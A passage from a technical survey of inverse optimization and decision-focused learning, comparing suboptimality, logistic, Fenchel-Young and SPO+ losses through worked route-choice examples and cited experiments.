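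The negative log-likelihood, also called the logistic loss, and the suboptimality loss are both Fenchel-Young losses. The logistic loss penalizes the zero vector for predicting that all three routes are equally likely, but under the suboptimality loss an observer with a poor candidate θ can improve the fit by shrinking it to zero.

The likelihood has the opposite problem. If the traveller only ever takes B, the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows along (1,1), and no finite θ maximizes it. When θ is very large, the smaller of B's leads over its two rivals determines the fit, so the best direction approaches (1,1), the margin method's solution. Ziebart and colleagues excluded such data from their theorem by assuming that every action has a positive probability. They noted that the observer can instead allow a small mismatch in the averages. Allowing each average to miss by up to λ is equivalent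 to subtracting λ(|θ1| + |θ2|) from the log-likelihood. For this traveller, λ = 0.1 gives θ = (1.98, 2.11) and λ = 0.01 gives (4.49, 4.62), so how reliable the traveller appears depends on the observer's choice of λ.

Varied choices do determine the scale of θ. If the traveller takes A, B and C on 20%, 60% and 20% of trips, the best fit is θ = (1.10, 1.10). If the shares are 5%, 90% and 5%, it is (2.89, 2.89). The traveller values delay and toll equally in both cases, but chooses more consistently in the second. The scale therefore measures the strength of preferences relative to the noise. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the data cannot separate preference strength from noise, which is why researchers usually fix the noise level, or "temperature", at 1.

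This makes it risky in the exponential model to normalize the weights, the usual remedy for the ambiguity of scale in inverse optimization. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 would also fix how noisy the traveller can be, so B's predicted share could never exceed 46%, even for a traveller who always took B. The ambiguity from reward shaping, however, remains after the change of model. Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping leaves the soft policy unchanged.

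Noise also seems to make the data more informative, but this depends on the form assumed for the noise. A single optimal choice of B allowed any ratio of toll weight to delay weight from 2/3 to 2, while the shares of 20%, 60% and 20% give a ratio of exactly 1. Suppose the traveller instead takes the best route on 40% of trips and picks one of the three at random on the rest. The shares are again 20%, 60% and 20%, but every ratio between 2/3 and 2 fits them equally well, whatever the scale of the weights.

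## 2011 to 2026: losses for noisy decisions turn out to be one family

Maximum entropy methods handle noise by giving every decision a probability. Operations researchers instead measured how badly each decision violates the optimality conditions. Until about 2010, they had mostly looked for an objective that makes one decision exactly optimal, and they kept the optimality conditions when they turned to many imperfect decisions.

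### From one exact decision to many imperfect ones

In *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011) used choices that are optimal or nearly optimal under several known settings, such as a consumer's purchases at different prices. Their loss is the smallest violation of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions over all choices of multipliers. In *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, Li, Wu and Mao (2025) write this loss as the size of the error in θ plus the size of the error in complementary slackness.

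For the triangle with corners A = (4,0), B = (2,1) and C = (0,4), the observed choice B and the candidate θ = (1,3), the best multipliers are 1.4 for the side through A and B and zero for the others. They produce (1.4, 2.8) instead of (1,3), so the loss is about 0.45.

Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis used a variational inequality in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium Using Inverse Optimization* (2013). Their loss is

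max over x in X of ∇f(x̂, θ)·(x̂ − x),

the largest saving that the slope of the cost at x̂ seems to promise. This also works when several decision makers respond to one another and no single optimization problem describes the outcome. The paper applies it to demand when firms compete and to congestion when every driver picks the best route given the others' choices.

The suboptimality loss of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues measures how far the cost could actually have been reduced, while the variational-inequality loss measures the reduction predicted from the slope at the chosen decision. The two are equal for a linear cost, because the slope is θ everywhere, but they can differ widely for a curved one. Suppose the cost is (x − 3)² for x between 0 and 4, and the decision maker chose 1. The cost is 4 at that choice and 0 at the best choice, 3, so the suboptimality loss is 4. The slope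 at 1 is −4, so if it stayed constant, moving to 4 would reduce the cost by 12, which is the variational-inequality loss.

Duality connects the suboptimality loss to the multiplier conditions. For the candidate (1,3), multipliers of 2 on the side through A and B and 1 on the side through A and C reproduce θ exactly. But B has one unit of slack on the side through A and C, so complementary slackness fails by 1, which is the suboptimality loss. In a linear programme, the suboptimality loss is the error in complementary slackness when the multipliers must reproduce θ exactly. Li and colleagues note that Chan and co-authors had already minimized this duality gap in 2014.

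### The suboptimality loss as a training loss

To learn from many decisions, the observer looks for the θ with the lowest average suboptimality loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues considered three kinds of imperfection: the true objective may not be among the candidates, the records may contain errors, and the decision maker may accept less than the best. They proposed a "bounded rationality loss" that ignores shortfalls up to δ, for a decision maker known to accept anything within δ of the best.

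Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues favor the suboptimality loss mainly for computational reasons. Minimizing the predictability loss, the squared distance between predicted and observed decisions, is NP-hard even for linear costs. The suboptimality loss is convex in θ whenever the candidate objectives are linear in θ. They compare this choice to classification, where researchers minimize a convex hinge loss instead of the number of errors.

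How well the suboptimality loss reflects prediction error depends on the curvature of the candidate cost. If the cost curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the loss is at least γ/2 times the squared distance between the observed and predicted decisions. A linear cost has γ = 0, so this bound does not limit prediction error in routing, scheduling and other linear problems. In these problems, the observer can also still make the loss zero by shrinking θ to zero.

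### The Fenchel-Young loss

Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, found a general recipe that produces this loss and many others. It starts from a regularizer Ω(x), a function that makes some decisions more attractive than others before any costs are considered. The convex conjugate of Ω is

Ω*(s) = max over x of [s·x − Ω(x)],

where s is a vector of scores. The Fenchel-Young loss is

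L = Ω*(s) + Ω(x̂) − s·x̂.

A cost is a negative score, so setting s = −θ gives

L(θ; x̂) = [θ·x̂ + Ω(x̂)] − min over x of [θ·x + Ω(x)].

This is the suboptimality loss of a forward problem with Ω added to the cost. It is never negative, because the objective value at x̂ cannot be below the minimum. It is convex in θ, because it is the maximum of linear functions of θ.

Write x_Ω(θ) for the decision that minimizes θ·x + Ω(x). The gradient of the loss is x̂ − x_Ω(θ), so a gradient step of size α is

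θ ← θ + α[x_Ω(θ) − x̂].

If the predicted decision incurs a higher toll than the observed one, the update raises the weight on toll. Every loss in the family gives this update, and the regularizer affects it only by changing the prediction.

### Three regularizers

The simplest regularizer is the indicator of the feasible set, which is 0 for x in X and infinite elsewhere. Sakaue and colleagues give a short proof that it produces the suboptimality loss. In cost notation:

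1. Ω*(−θ) = max over x in X of (−θ·x) = −θ·x(θ).
2. Ω(x̂) = 0, because x̂ is feasible.
3. L = −θ·x(θ) + 0 + θ·x̂ = θ·x̂ − θ·x(θ).

The proof does not require x̂ to be optimal or X to be convex. With a step size of 1, the update is Collins's 2002 structured perceptron, which is why Blondel and colleagues call this the structured perceptron loss.

For the entropy regularizer, let the decision be a list of probabilities p, one for each route, and let Ω(p) = Σ p log p. Minimizing Σ p(x)θ·x + Σ p(x) log p(x) gives p(x) = exp(−θ·x)/Z(θ), and the minimum is −log Z(θ). The observed route has probability 1, so its entropy is zero and the loss is

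L = θ·x̂ + log Z(θ) = −log p(x̂).

This is the logistic loss, the negative log-likelihood that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning minimizes. To define Ω on average delay and toll instead of probabilities, Blondel and colleagues choose the highest-entropy distribution with the given averages, the same principle Ziebart and colleagues used.

A quadratic regularizer, Ω(p) = ½Σp², gives a sparse alternative. The prediction is the list of probabilities nearest to the scores, and some of those probabilities can be exactly zero. For θ = (0.1, 0.3), the exponential model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.19, while the quadratic one gives 0.55, 0.45 and 0. If the traveller then took C, the quadratic model's negative log-likelihood would be infinite. Its Fenchel-Young loss would be only about 1, because a Fenchel-Young loss is not a negative log-likelihood outside the entropy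 case.

Listing probabilities is impractical when there are billions of decisions. The SparseMAP loss applies the quadratic regularizer directly to the decision vector, so the prediction is the point of the feasible polytope nearest to −θ. This point is a mixture of a few whole decisions, and an algorithm can find it by calling an ordinary forward solver repeatedly. *Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses* (2025) analyzes the logistic and SparseMAP losses together because both regularizers are strongly convex. Strong convexity makes the predictions change smoothly with θ, whereas the unregularized solution jumps from one corner of the polytope to another.

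Sparsity is closely tied to margins. A loss has a margin if it falls to zero once the observed decision leads every rival by a fixed amount. Blondel and colleagues proved that, for entropies that are a sum of one term per option, the loss has a margin exactly when the prediction can give some options zero probability. In a family called Tsallis entropies, with a parameter α, the required lead is 1/(α − 1):

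- at α = 1, the ordinary entropy, no finite lead is enough;
- at α = 2, the quadratic case, the lead is 1;
- as α grows without limit, the lead shrinks to zero and the loss becomes the suboptimality loss.

### Adding a distance

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues fixed the suboptimality loss by adding a distance between decisions, Δ(x, x̂). Their augmented suboptimality loss is the structured hinge loss with this distance as the margin. It also has the Fenchel-Young form, with the regularizer −Δ(x, x̂) on the feasible set. This regularizer depends on the observed decision, which is unknown at prediction time, so the distance term is used only in training.

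The training problem is maximum margin planning when the cost is linear in x, Δ counts the components in which two decisions differ, and the observer also penalizes the Euclidean norm of θ. More generally, when the feasible set is finite, each decision can be treated as a class in a classification problem, and the training problem is a structured support vector machine. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues arrived at the same training problem by looking for the rationalizing objective that best withstands small changes in the data. They call this objective the incenter.

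For the three routes, a margin of 1 against each rival gave θ = (1, 1). If Δ is the Euclidean distance between routes, the margin is 2.24 against A and 3.61 against C, and the shortest θ with zero loss is (2.58, 2.92). The ratio of the second component to the first rises from 1 to 1.13, although the traveller's choice is the same.

The operations research version handles some cases that earlier margin methods did not, such as decisions that are partly continuous. If a decision includes the amount of goods on each truck, the feasible set is infinite, so the alternatives cannot all be listed. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues measure distance in the continuous part by the largest difference in any one component. They split the maximization over alternatives into one concave problem for each component and sign, and use duality to turn training into a finite convex programme.

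Records may also contain infeasible decisions, for example when a delivery log omits a customer. The suboptimality loss can then be negative. If the traveller's route is recorded as (2, 0.5), its cost at θ = (1,1) is 2.5, which is lower than that of any real route, so the loss is −0.5. Replacing negative losses with zero prevents such records from lowering a candidate's total loss and keeps the loss convex.

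### The family in one table

| Regularizer | Added margin | Loss | Operations research or economics | Structured prediction | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator of X | none | θ·x̂ − min θ·x | suboptimality loss | structured perceptron loss | maximum margin planning without its margin |
| Indicator of X | Δ(x, x̂) | max [θ·x̂ − θ·x + Δ(x, x̂)] | augmented suboptimality loss | structured hinge loss | maximum margin planning |
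| Negative entropy | none | θ·x̂ + log Σ exp(−θ·x) | logit likelihood | conditional random field loss | maximum entropy |
| Negative entropy | Δ(x, x̂) | θ·x̂ + log Σ exp(Δ(x, x̂) − θ·x) | no usual name | softmax-margin loss | no usual name |
| Quadratic, ½‖x‖² | none | θ·x̂ + ½‖x̂‖² − min [θ·x + ½‖x‖²] | Fenchel-Young loss | SparseMAP loss | no usual name |

The minima and maxima run over the feasible set, or over its convex hull in the quadratic case, and the sums run over all decisions.

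For the traveller who takes B, the hinge loss has a margin of 1, and the quadratic loss is computed on route probabilities.

| θ | Suboptimality | Hinge | Logistic | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | 2 | 1.31 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |

Only the suboptimality loss is zero at (0,0). Scaling the poor candidate (1,3) toward zero also lowers the logistic and quadratic losses, but only up to a point. Along that line, the logistic loss reaches its minimum of 0.90 at about (0.24, 0.73), then rises as the weights approach zero.

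### Learning one decision at a time

Because the suboptimality loss belongs to this family, general results on online learning apply to it. In each round, the observer holds weights θₜ, recommends x(θₜ) and then sees the actual choice x̂ₜ. The regret is the total decision regret over T rounds. Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider showed in 2017 that it grows no faster than √T, and Sakaue and colleagues use the gradient of the Fenchel-Young loss to explain why. Write gₜ = x̂ₜ − x(θₜ) for this gradient. The sum of the suboptimality loss and the decision regret is then gₜ·(θₜ − θ*), a quantity that standard online methods bound. In gradient descent, for example, each step reduces the squared distance from θₜ to θ* by at least 2αgₜ·(θₜ − θ*) − α²‖gₜ‖². The squared distance cannot fall below zero. So if D is the largest distance between two allowed weight vectors and K the largest distance between two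 decisions,

Σ gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) ≤ D²/(2α) + αTK²/2,

which equals DK√T for the best step size, α = D/(K√T).

For the three routes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, DK = 8. The average regret is therefore at most 0.8 per trip over 100 trips and 0.08 over 10,000. These bounds hold even if the available routes change from trip to trip, as long as no two are further apart than A and C.

Later work improved the bound by using the extra information that an optimal choice gives compared with an ordinary gradient. By 2021, methods that track the region where θ* can lie had reduced the bound's growth to n log T, where n is the number of attributes, but each round took longer to compute than the last. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) achieved the same rate with a fixed amount of computation per round. They used the online Newton step, which adapts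 the step size to each direction.

The latest bounds do not grow with T. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose total regret stays below 13√n for any number of rounds, if the weights and decisions all have length at most 1. The algorithm takes shorter steps in directions where it has already received corrections, and lifts each restriction once the estimate has moved far enough from where the correction occurred. It is deterministic and runs in polynomial time, whereas an earlier method with the same growth in n could need exponentially many optimizations per round, as a function of n. After rescaling, the new bound for the three routes is about 74 units in total, which is lower than 8√T from the 85th trip onward.

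No method can improve on √n by more than a constant factor. Suppose each of the first n rounds offers a choice between more and less of a new attribute, and each attribute's true weight is 1/√n or −1/√n with equal probability. The observer can only guess, so it is wrong half the time on average. Each mistake loses 2/√n, so the expected total loss is √n.

These bounds assume good decisions. Gupta and colleagues require each observed choice to be at least as good as the observer's recommendation, judged by the decision maker's own objective, and erratic travellers will not always meet this condition. For imperfect choices, *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* applies a related method to the suboptimality loss and bounds the regret by a multiple of n log T + √(S n log T), where S is the total amount by which the choices fall short of optimal. If a traveller falls short by a fixed amount on every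 trip, S grows in proportion to T and the bound again grows roughly as √T.

### A smooth estimator for noisy decisions

Li and colleagues applied the SparseMAP loss to inverse optimization. They add (λ/2)‖x‖² to the cost and fit θ by stochastic gradient descent, solving the regularized forward problem for a small batch of observations at each step. Their theory assumes that each observation is the optimal decision plus noise with mean zero, so observations may be infeasible.

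They bound the decision error, which is the expected squared distance between the decisions that θ and θ* select:

decision error ≤ 2 × E‖x_λ(θ) − x(θ)‖² + (4/λ) × (excess training loss).

Here x_λ(θ) is the regularized decision, and the excess loss is the expected loss at θ minus its minimum. A smaller λ reduces the first term, because the regularized decision approaches the true one, but it multiplies any excess loss by a larger number.

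The first term, which is quadratic, can hide an error in the candidate weights. With λ = 0.1, the value in Li and colleagues' main experiments, and candidate weights (0.1, 0.3), routes A, B and C cost 1.2, 0.75 and 2 when the quadratic term is included. B also beats every mixture of the routes, so the candidate fits the traveller's choice of B with zero loss. Without the quadratic term, A has the lowest cost under the same candidate. Weights ten times as long, (1, 3), have a loss of 0.45, so the quadratic term hides the error only when the costs are small compared with λ. Li and colleagues exclude such cases from their analysis by assuming a lower limit on the length of the cost vector.

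In one simulation, the decision maker chose each component of x between −1 and 1, and the researchers added noise to the choices. With 1,000 observations, minimizing the suboptimality loss gave weights close to zero. Their signs were still right, and only the signs affect the decision in this problem, so the decision error was zero. The Fenchel-Young estimator also had zero decision error, and its weights were closer to the true ones, with a total error of 2.19 against 5.50, but more data hardly improved them. In a second simulation, where the sizes of the weights affected the choice, the total error was 0.38 for the Fenchel-Young estimator and 4.56 for the suboptimality loss. Their decision errors were much closer, at 1.33 and 1.60 respectively.

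Li and colleagues also used travel times between 45 districts of downtown Los Angeles, recorded by Uber in 2018 and 2019. The task was to learn how travel times on 93 links depend on 12 features such as wind speed and visibility, given only the shortest paths. With two years of data, the results on the test set were:

| Method | Extra travel time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fenchel-Young loss | 0.84% | 11 s |
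| Maximum optimality margin | 3.26% | 1,218 s |
| Karush-Kuhn-Tucker residual | 12.40% | 281 s |
| Suboptimality loss, with smoothed data | 29.28% | 839 s |
| Suboptimality loss | 30.41% | 256 s |

The maximum optimality margin method, which Sun, Liu and Li published in 2023, requires the optimality conditions of a linear programme to hold by a margin. It came second, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from ruling out near-zero weights. The comparison leaves out the augmented suboptimality loss, so it cannot show whether smoothing works better than an added distance. The difference in speed comes partly from how the losses were minimised, because the competing methods solved one large programme containing all the data, although the suboptimality loss also permits gradient steps. Li and colleagues computed the "observed" paths from the recorded travel times, so the test involves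 real variation in traffic but no human choices.

### Objectives that improve on the decision maker

All these losses treat the observed decision as the target, which is a drawback when the decision is clearly poor. For example, if the traveller takes a new route D = (2,2), which has the same delay as B and twice the toll, no positive weights make D optimal. Among nonnegative weights that add up to 1, the suboptimality loss is lowest at (0.6, 0.4), where D costs 2 and both B and C cost 1.6. The observer may then recommend C, whose toll is twice D's.

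Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, instead looks for weights whose optimal decision is at least as good as the observed one in every attribute. For costs, the outperformance suboptimality loss is

[min of θ·x over x in X with x ≤ x̂] − [min of θ·x over all x in X],

where x ≤ x̂ means that x has no more of any attribute than x̂. Only B and D itself satisfy this for the traveller who took D. The loss is therefore zero whenever B is optimal, which is the whole range of ratios from 2/3 to 2.

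This loss equals the smallest suboptimality loss that the observer can get by replacing x̂ with a decision at least as good in every attribute. A minimum of convex functions is usually not convex, so a search can stop at a local minimum. One of Kitaoka's algorithms alternates between holding θ fixed while it replaces each observed decision with the one that has the lowest objective value among those at least as good in every attribute, and holding the replacements fixed while it minimizes the ordinary suboptimality loss over θ.

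Five experiments, each with three optimization methods, measured how far the predicted decisions fell short of the observed ones in each attribute, which is what the new loss targets. The new loss gave smaller shortfalls than the suboptimality loss in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Kitaoka also proved that if some weights always select a unique decision that outperforms the observed one, then with N observations the probability of failing on a new problem falls in proportion to 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors.

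The observer must know whether more or less of each attribute is better, as in the apprenticeship method of Syed and colleagues. Suitable weights may also not exist. A route with delay 3 and toll 0.9 has less delay than A and a lower toll than B, so neither is better on both attributes. Yet for any nonnegative weights, the weighted total of delay and toll for A or B is no higher than for this route. If the traveller takes it, no positive weights bring the loss to zero.

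## 2017 onward: training predictions for the decisions they lead to

Inverse optimization infers costs from decisions because the observer cannot see the costs. In predict-then-optimize, the planner has records of past costs and uses a model trained on them to predict today's costs before solving the forward problem.

When a model predicts costs for an optimization solver, companies usually train it by least squares. This minimizes the squared difference between predicted and recorded costs, regardless of what the solver will do with the predictions. Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed in 2017 to train the model on the cost of the decisions it leads to, an approach now called decision-focused learning.

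### Why the closest prediction can lead to a worse decision

Suppose that the true costs per unit of delay and toll are (1,1), so that routes A = (4,0), B = (2,1) and C = (0,4) cost 4, 3 and 4. The prediction (3,3) has a squared error of 8 but still selects B. The prediction (1, 2.1) has a squared error of only 1.21, but it selects A, which costs one unit more than B. *PolyStepOR* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which a large error may leave the decision unchanged while a small error near a boundary between decisions can lead to a much worse one.

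With a linear objective, the expected cost of a decision is the mean cost vector times the decision, so a model that predicts the mean correctly in every context always leads to the best decision. The conflict between accurate predictions and good decisions arises when the model cannot fit the mean in every context.

For example, a driver chooses between a motorway and a back road. The motorway is a minute faster in dry weather and in light rain, but floods in heavy rain and is then eight minutes slower. The model must be a straight line in rainfall:

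| Rainfall | Motorway time minus back road time | Least-squares line | Another line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2.5 | −5 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Total squared error | | 13.5 | 32.25 |
| Total minutes wasted | | 1 | 0 |

The least-squares line tilts towards the flooded day and gives the driver the wrong route in light rain. The other line fits worse but changes sign in the right place. Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example with 20 data points and two roads. Their lines trained for decisions look nothing like the data but still lead to the right road every time.

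### From the SPO loss to SPO+

Let c be the true cost vector, ĉ the prediction, and x(c) and x(ĉ) the best decisions under each. The smart predict-then-optimize loss, or SPO loss, is the decision regret

c·x(ĉ) − c·x(c),

with ties under ĉ broken in the worst way. It is hard to minimize because it changes only when the decision changes. For predictions of the form (1, b) in the three-route example, it is 0 when b is strictly between 2/3 and 2, and 1 everywhere else. At (1,3) its slope is zero, which gives a training algorithm no hint that b should fall. Elmachtoub and Grigas also show that counting the errors of a yes-or-no classifier is a special case of the SPO loss, so minimizing it can be NP-hard.

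They therefore derived a convex upper bound, called SPO+. Write z(ĉ) for the lowest predicted cost, ĉ·x(ĉ).

1. Every decision x that is optimal for ĉ satisfies ĉ·x = z(ĉ). For any number α, the regret therefore equals the maximum of c·x − αĉ·x over these decisions, plus αz(ĉ) − c·x(c).
2. Letting x range over the whole feasible set can only raise the maximum, so the result is an upper bound on the regret. By duality, the bound approaches the regret as α grows.
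3. Set α = 2 for every record. A common α only rescales the predictions, and the value 2 puts them on the same scale as the true costs.
4. The term 2z(ĉ) is concave and would spoil convexity. Replace it with 2ĉ·x(c), which is linear in ĉ and at least as large, because x(c) is one of the feasible decisions.

The result is

SPO+ loss = max over x of [c·x − 2ĉ·x] + 2ĉ·x(c) − c·x(c).

For the prediction (1,3), the bound after step 3 still equals the regret of 1. Step 4 replaces the predicted cost of A, which is 4, with that of B, which is 5. This adds 2 × (5 − 4) = 2, so the SPO+ loss is 3. Step 4 always adds twice the suboptimality loss of x(c) under the prediction, so the SPO+ loss is at least the decision regret plus twice that suboptimality loss.

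Rearranging the formula gives

max over x of [(c·x − c·x(c)) + 2ĉ·x(c) − 2ĉ·x].

This is the structured hinge loss with weights 2ĉ, and the margin required against each rival is that rival's regret. A planner with cost records can calculate these margins, whereas an observer who sees only decisions has to choose them. In the three-route example, both margins equal 1.

At each gradient step, the planner solves the forward problem with costs 2ĉ − c once for each record used. A subgradient of the SPO+ loss is 2[x(c) − x(2ĉ − c)]. At ĉ = (1,3), the modified costs are (1,5) and A is optimal, so the subgradient is 2[(2,1) − (4,0)] = (−4, 2). A step of size 0.25 moves the prediction to (2, 2.5), where B is optimal. If the feasible set is a polytope and the prediction model is linear, the training problem is a linear programme. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) still uses SPO+ instead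 of the SPO loss because the SPO loss is not convex.

### What recorded costs add to inverse optimization

Decision regret and the suboptimality loss are the same function with the true and predicted costs swapped, so computing regret requires recorded costs, while computing the suboptimality loss requires only recorded decisions. The suboptimality loss is also easier to minimize in training because it is convex in the predicted costs, whereas regret is discontinuous in them.

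The table compares the losses when the truth is (1,1):

| Prediction | Route chosen | Decision regret | Suboptimality loss | SPO+ loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | A | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| (0, 0) | tie | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1.9) | B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

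Predicting zero gives a suboptimality loss of zero but an SPO+ loss of 1. The recorded costs therefore rule out this trivial answer and set a minimum scale: along the direction (1,1), the SPO+ loss first reaches zero at (0.5, 0.5). A single record sets no maximum scale, since the loss is also zero at (3,3). When costs vary from day to day, the mean cost vector, including its scale, can be the only minimizer of the average loss, but this requires conditions on how the costs vary. Elmachtoub and Grigas construct a lopsided cost distribution for which predicting zero minimizes the average SPO+ loss.

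A planner who knows past costs can always compute which decisions would have been best and then apply inverse optimization to them. Chan and colleagues use this step to recast decision-focused learning as an inverse problem whose objective depends on context. They suggest that researchers in each field could borrow the other's algorithms, since decision-focused learning relies mostly on gradient methods and inverse optimization on duality and cutting planes.

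Decisions alone can be very informative if they are exactly optimal for weights of the assumed form. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, study this case with d unknown weights and T observed decisions. They choose one set of weights that rationalizes all the observations, for example by minimizing a strictly convex function. With probability 1 − β, these weights fail to make the expert's next decision optimal at most

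2(d + log(1/β))/T

of the time. With 10 weights and 1,000 decisions, this is 2.6% at 95% confidence. The comparable bound for the SPO loss shrinks only like 1/√T despite the richer data, but it makes weaker assumptions about where the data come from.

### The maximum optimality margin

*Maximum Optimality Margin* (Sun, Liu and Li, 2023) presents one method for both contextual and inverse linear programming. It trains on optimal decisions, with or without contexts, and does not need the objective coefficients. In a linear programme, a decision at a corner is optimal when every binding constraint has a nonnegative multiplier. The method penalizes any shortfall of these multipliers below 1, as well as the size of the model's weights.

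At route B, the rationalizing objectives are π₁(1,2) + π₂(3,2) with nonnegative multipliers. The shortest cost vector that meets the margin has π₁ = π₂ = 1, which gives (4,4) and a ratio of 1. The zero vector misses both margins by 1, so its loss is 2. But the shortest vector depends on how the analyst writes the constraints. Doubling x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4 to 2x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 8 leaves the feasible set unchanged but changes the shortest vector to (5,6).

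The fixed margin also ignores how serious a mistake is, so it is the same whether taking the wrong road wastes a minute or an hour. SPO+ requires a larger margin where the loss would be greater, but it can do so only because its training data include the costs.

### The shortest-path experiment

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on simulated trips across a 5 × 5 grid, from the northwest corner to the southeast, moving only south or east. The grid has 40 edges, and the cost of each depends on five features that follow a normal distribution. Edge j costs

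[(bⱼ·u/√5 + 3)^k + 1] × noise,

where u is the list of features and bⱼ a random list of zeros and ones. The degree k controls the misspecification. All the models except one were linear, so they could be exactly right when k = 1 and became increasingly wrong as k rose to 2, 4, 6 and 8. The noise factor was either fixed at 1 or uniform between 0.5 and 1.5.

They compared SPO+ with least squares, with a linear model that minimizes absolute errors, and with random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curved relationships. The training sets had 100, 1,000 or 5,000 records. For each combination, they ran 50 simulations and measured total regret on 10,000 new trips as a share of the lowest possible total cost.

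- For degrees 1 and 2, the three linear methods performed about equally, and least squares was slightly ahead when there was noise.
- For higher degrees, SPO+ was generally best. With 5,000 records, random forests matched it.
- With 1,000 records and degree 6 or 8, random forests beat least squares but were far behind SPO+.

A second experiment, on portfolios of 50 assets, showed a similar pattern, but SPO+ outperformed the other methods only at higher degrees than before. SPO+ also took longer to train. On the grid with 5,000 records, Elmachtoub and Grigas needed between 1 and 15 minutes to fit one SPO+ model and a few seconds for each of the others.

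In the experiment, training for decisions had an advantage when a linear model had to approximate a strongly curved relationship, and the simulation's designers chose how curved to make it. This result does not show that training for decisions is better in general.

### When plain estimation does better

In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) proved that least squares can need far less data when the model is correct. In their simplest example, the decision is a number between −1 and 1, and its cost per unit is a feature u plus noise. The best decision is −1 when u is positive and 1 when u is negative. The model's slope in u is fixed at 1, so training has to estimate only where the predicted cost crosses zero.

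Least squares has an expected regret of 1/(2n) after n records if the noise has variance 1, so ten times as much data divides the regret by ten. Minimizing the regret on past records is slower. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 records, its regret fell roughly as n to the power −2/3, so ten times as much data divided it by less than five. It is slower because moving the crossing point between two neighbouring values of u changes none of the past decisions, and so leaves the regret on past records the same. Least squares also uses the sizes of the costs to locate the crossing point.

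The general result depends on how often the best decision is only slightly better than the next. Suppose that the chance of a gap smaller than δ shrinks like δ to the power a. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is then at most of order

- n^(−(1+a)/2) for least squares;
- n^(−(1+a)/(2+a)) for minimizing past regret.

The example has a = 1. If a = 0, near-ties can be common and both rates are 1/√n. Hu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on the slower rate using only the fact that the model can produce the best decision rule.

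Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, found the same reversal for smooth, nonlinear costs. With a correct model, the regret of both approaches shrinks like 1/n, where n is the sample size, but in large samples maximum likelihood estimation is never more likely than decision training to exceed any given level of regret. This is because regret near the optimum grows with the square of the error in the parameters, and maximum likelihood has the smallest possible error variance in large samples. With a wrong model, regret may not shrink to zero under either approach, and its limit is never higher under decision training than under maximum likelihood.

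A stocking problem shows how training on past costs can do worse than estimating demand directly when the demand model is correct. Suppose a shop loses nine times as much on each unit it runs short as on each unit left over. It should then order the amount that demand stays below on 90% of days. The manager assumes that demand is normal with a standard deviation of 10 and must estimate the mean, which is really 100. If the assumption is right, the best order is 112.8, and estimating the mean and adding 12.8 has about a third of the expected regret of training on past costs. Training on past costs in effect looks for the level that demand stayed below on 90% of past days.

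If the true standard deviation is 20, the best order is 125.6. Estimation settles on an order of 112.8, however many days the manager records. Decision training reaches 125.6, but only by overestimating mean demand as 112.8 when the real mean is 100.

### A wrong model or a more flexible one

These results don't settle what a planner should do when a simple model is wrong, because a more flexible model is also an option. Hu and colleagues compared least squares and SPO+ on a 5 × 5 grid with costs of degree 5 and up to 1,000 records. With a correctly specified model, least squares could do better. With a linear model in the raw features, SPO+ did better, though its regret could still be high. With a flexible kernel model, least squares came close to its performance under the correct model, and SPO+ had higher regret. Part of that gap may come from the training procedure, because they had to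 train SPO+ with stochastic gradient descent when the kernel model used more than 500 records.

The result seems to conflict with Elmachtoub and Grigas's random forests, which needed 5,000 records to match SPO+. The two experiments used different flexible models and different cost functions, so the number of records a flexible model needs to make up for ignoring the decision in training probably varies a great deal. Hu and colleagues also point out that SPO+'s guarantee of finding the best decisions assumes a correct model, and in that case they expect least squares to do better. In *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, Liu and Grigas (2021) strengthened this guarantee by bounding the excess regret in terms of the excess SPO+ loss.

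Whether the choices will stay the same also matters. Hu and colleagues value ordinary predictions partly because a planner can use them to ask what would happen under different constraints. Suppose that the back road in the rainfall example gets a toll equivalent to five minutes of travel. In heavy rain, the back road is still better by three minutes. The least-squares line now puts it ahead by 1.5 minutes and leads to the right choice at all three levels of rainfall. The line that previously led to no mistakes now puts the motorway ahead by one minute in heavy rain, so following it wastes three minutes. Training for one set of decisions can therefore lose some of the transfer to new circumstances that makes an objective worth learning.

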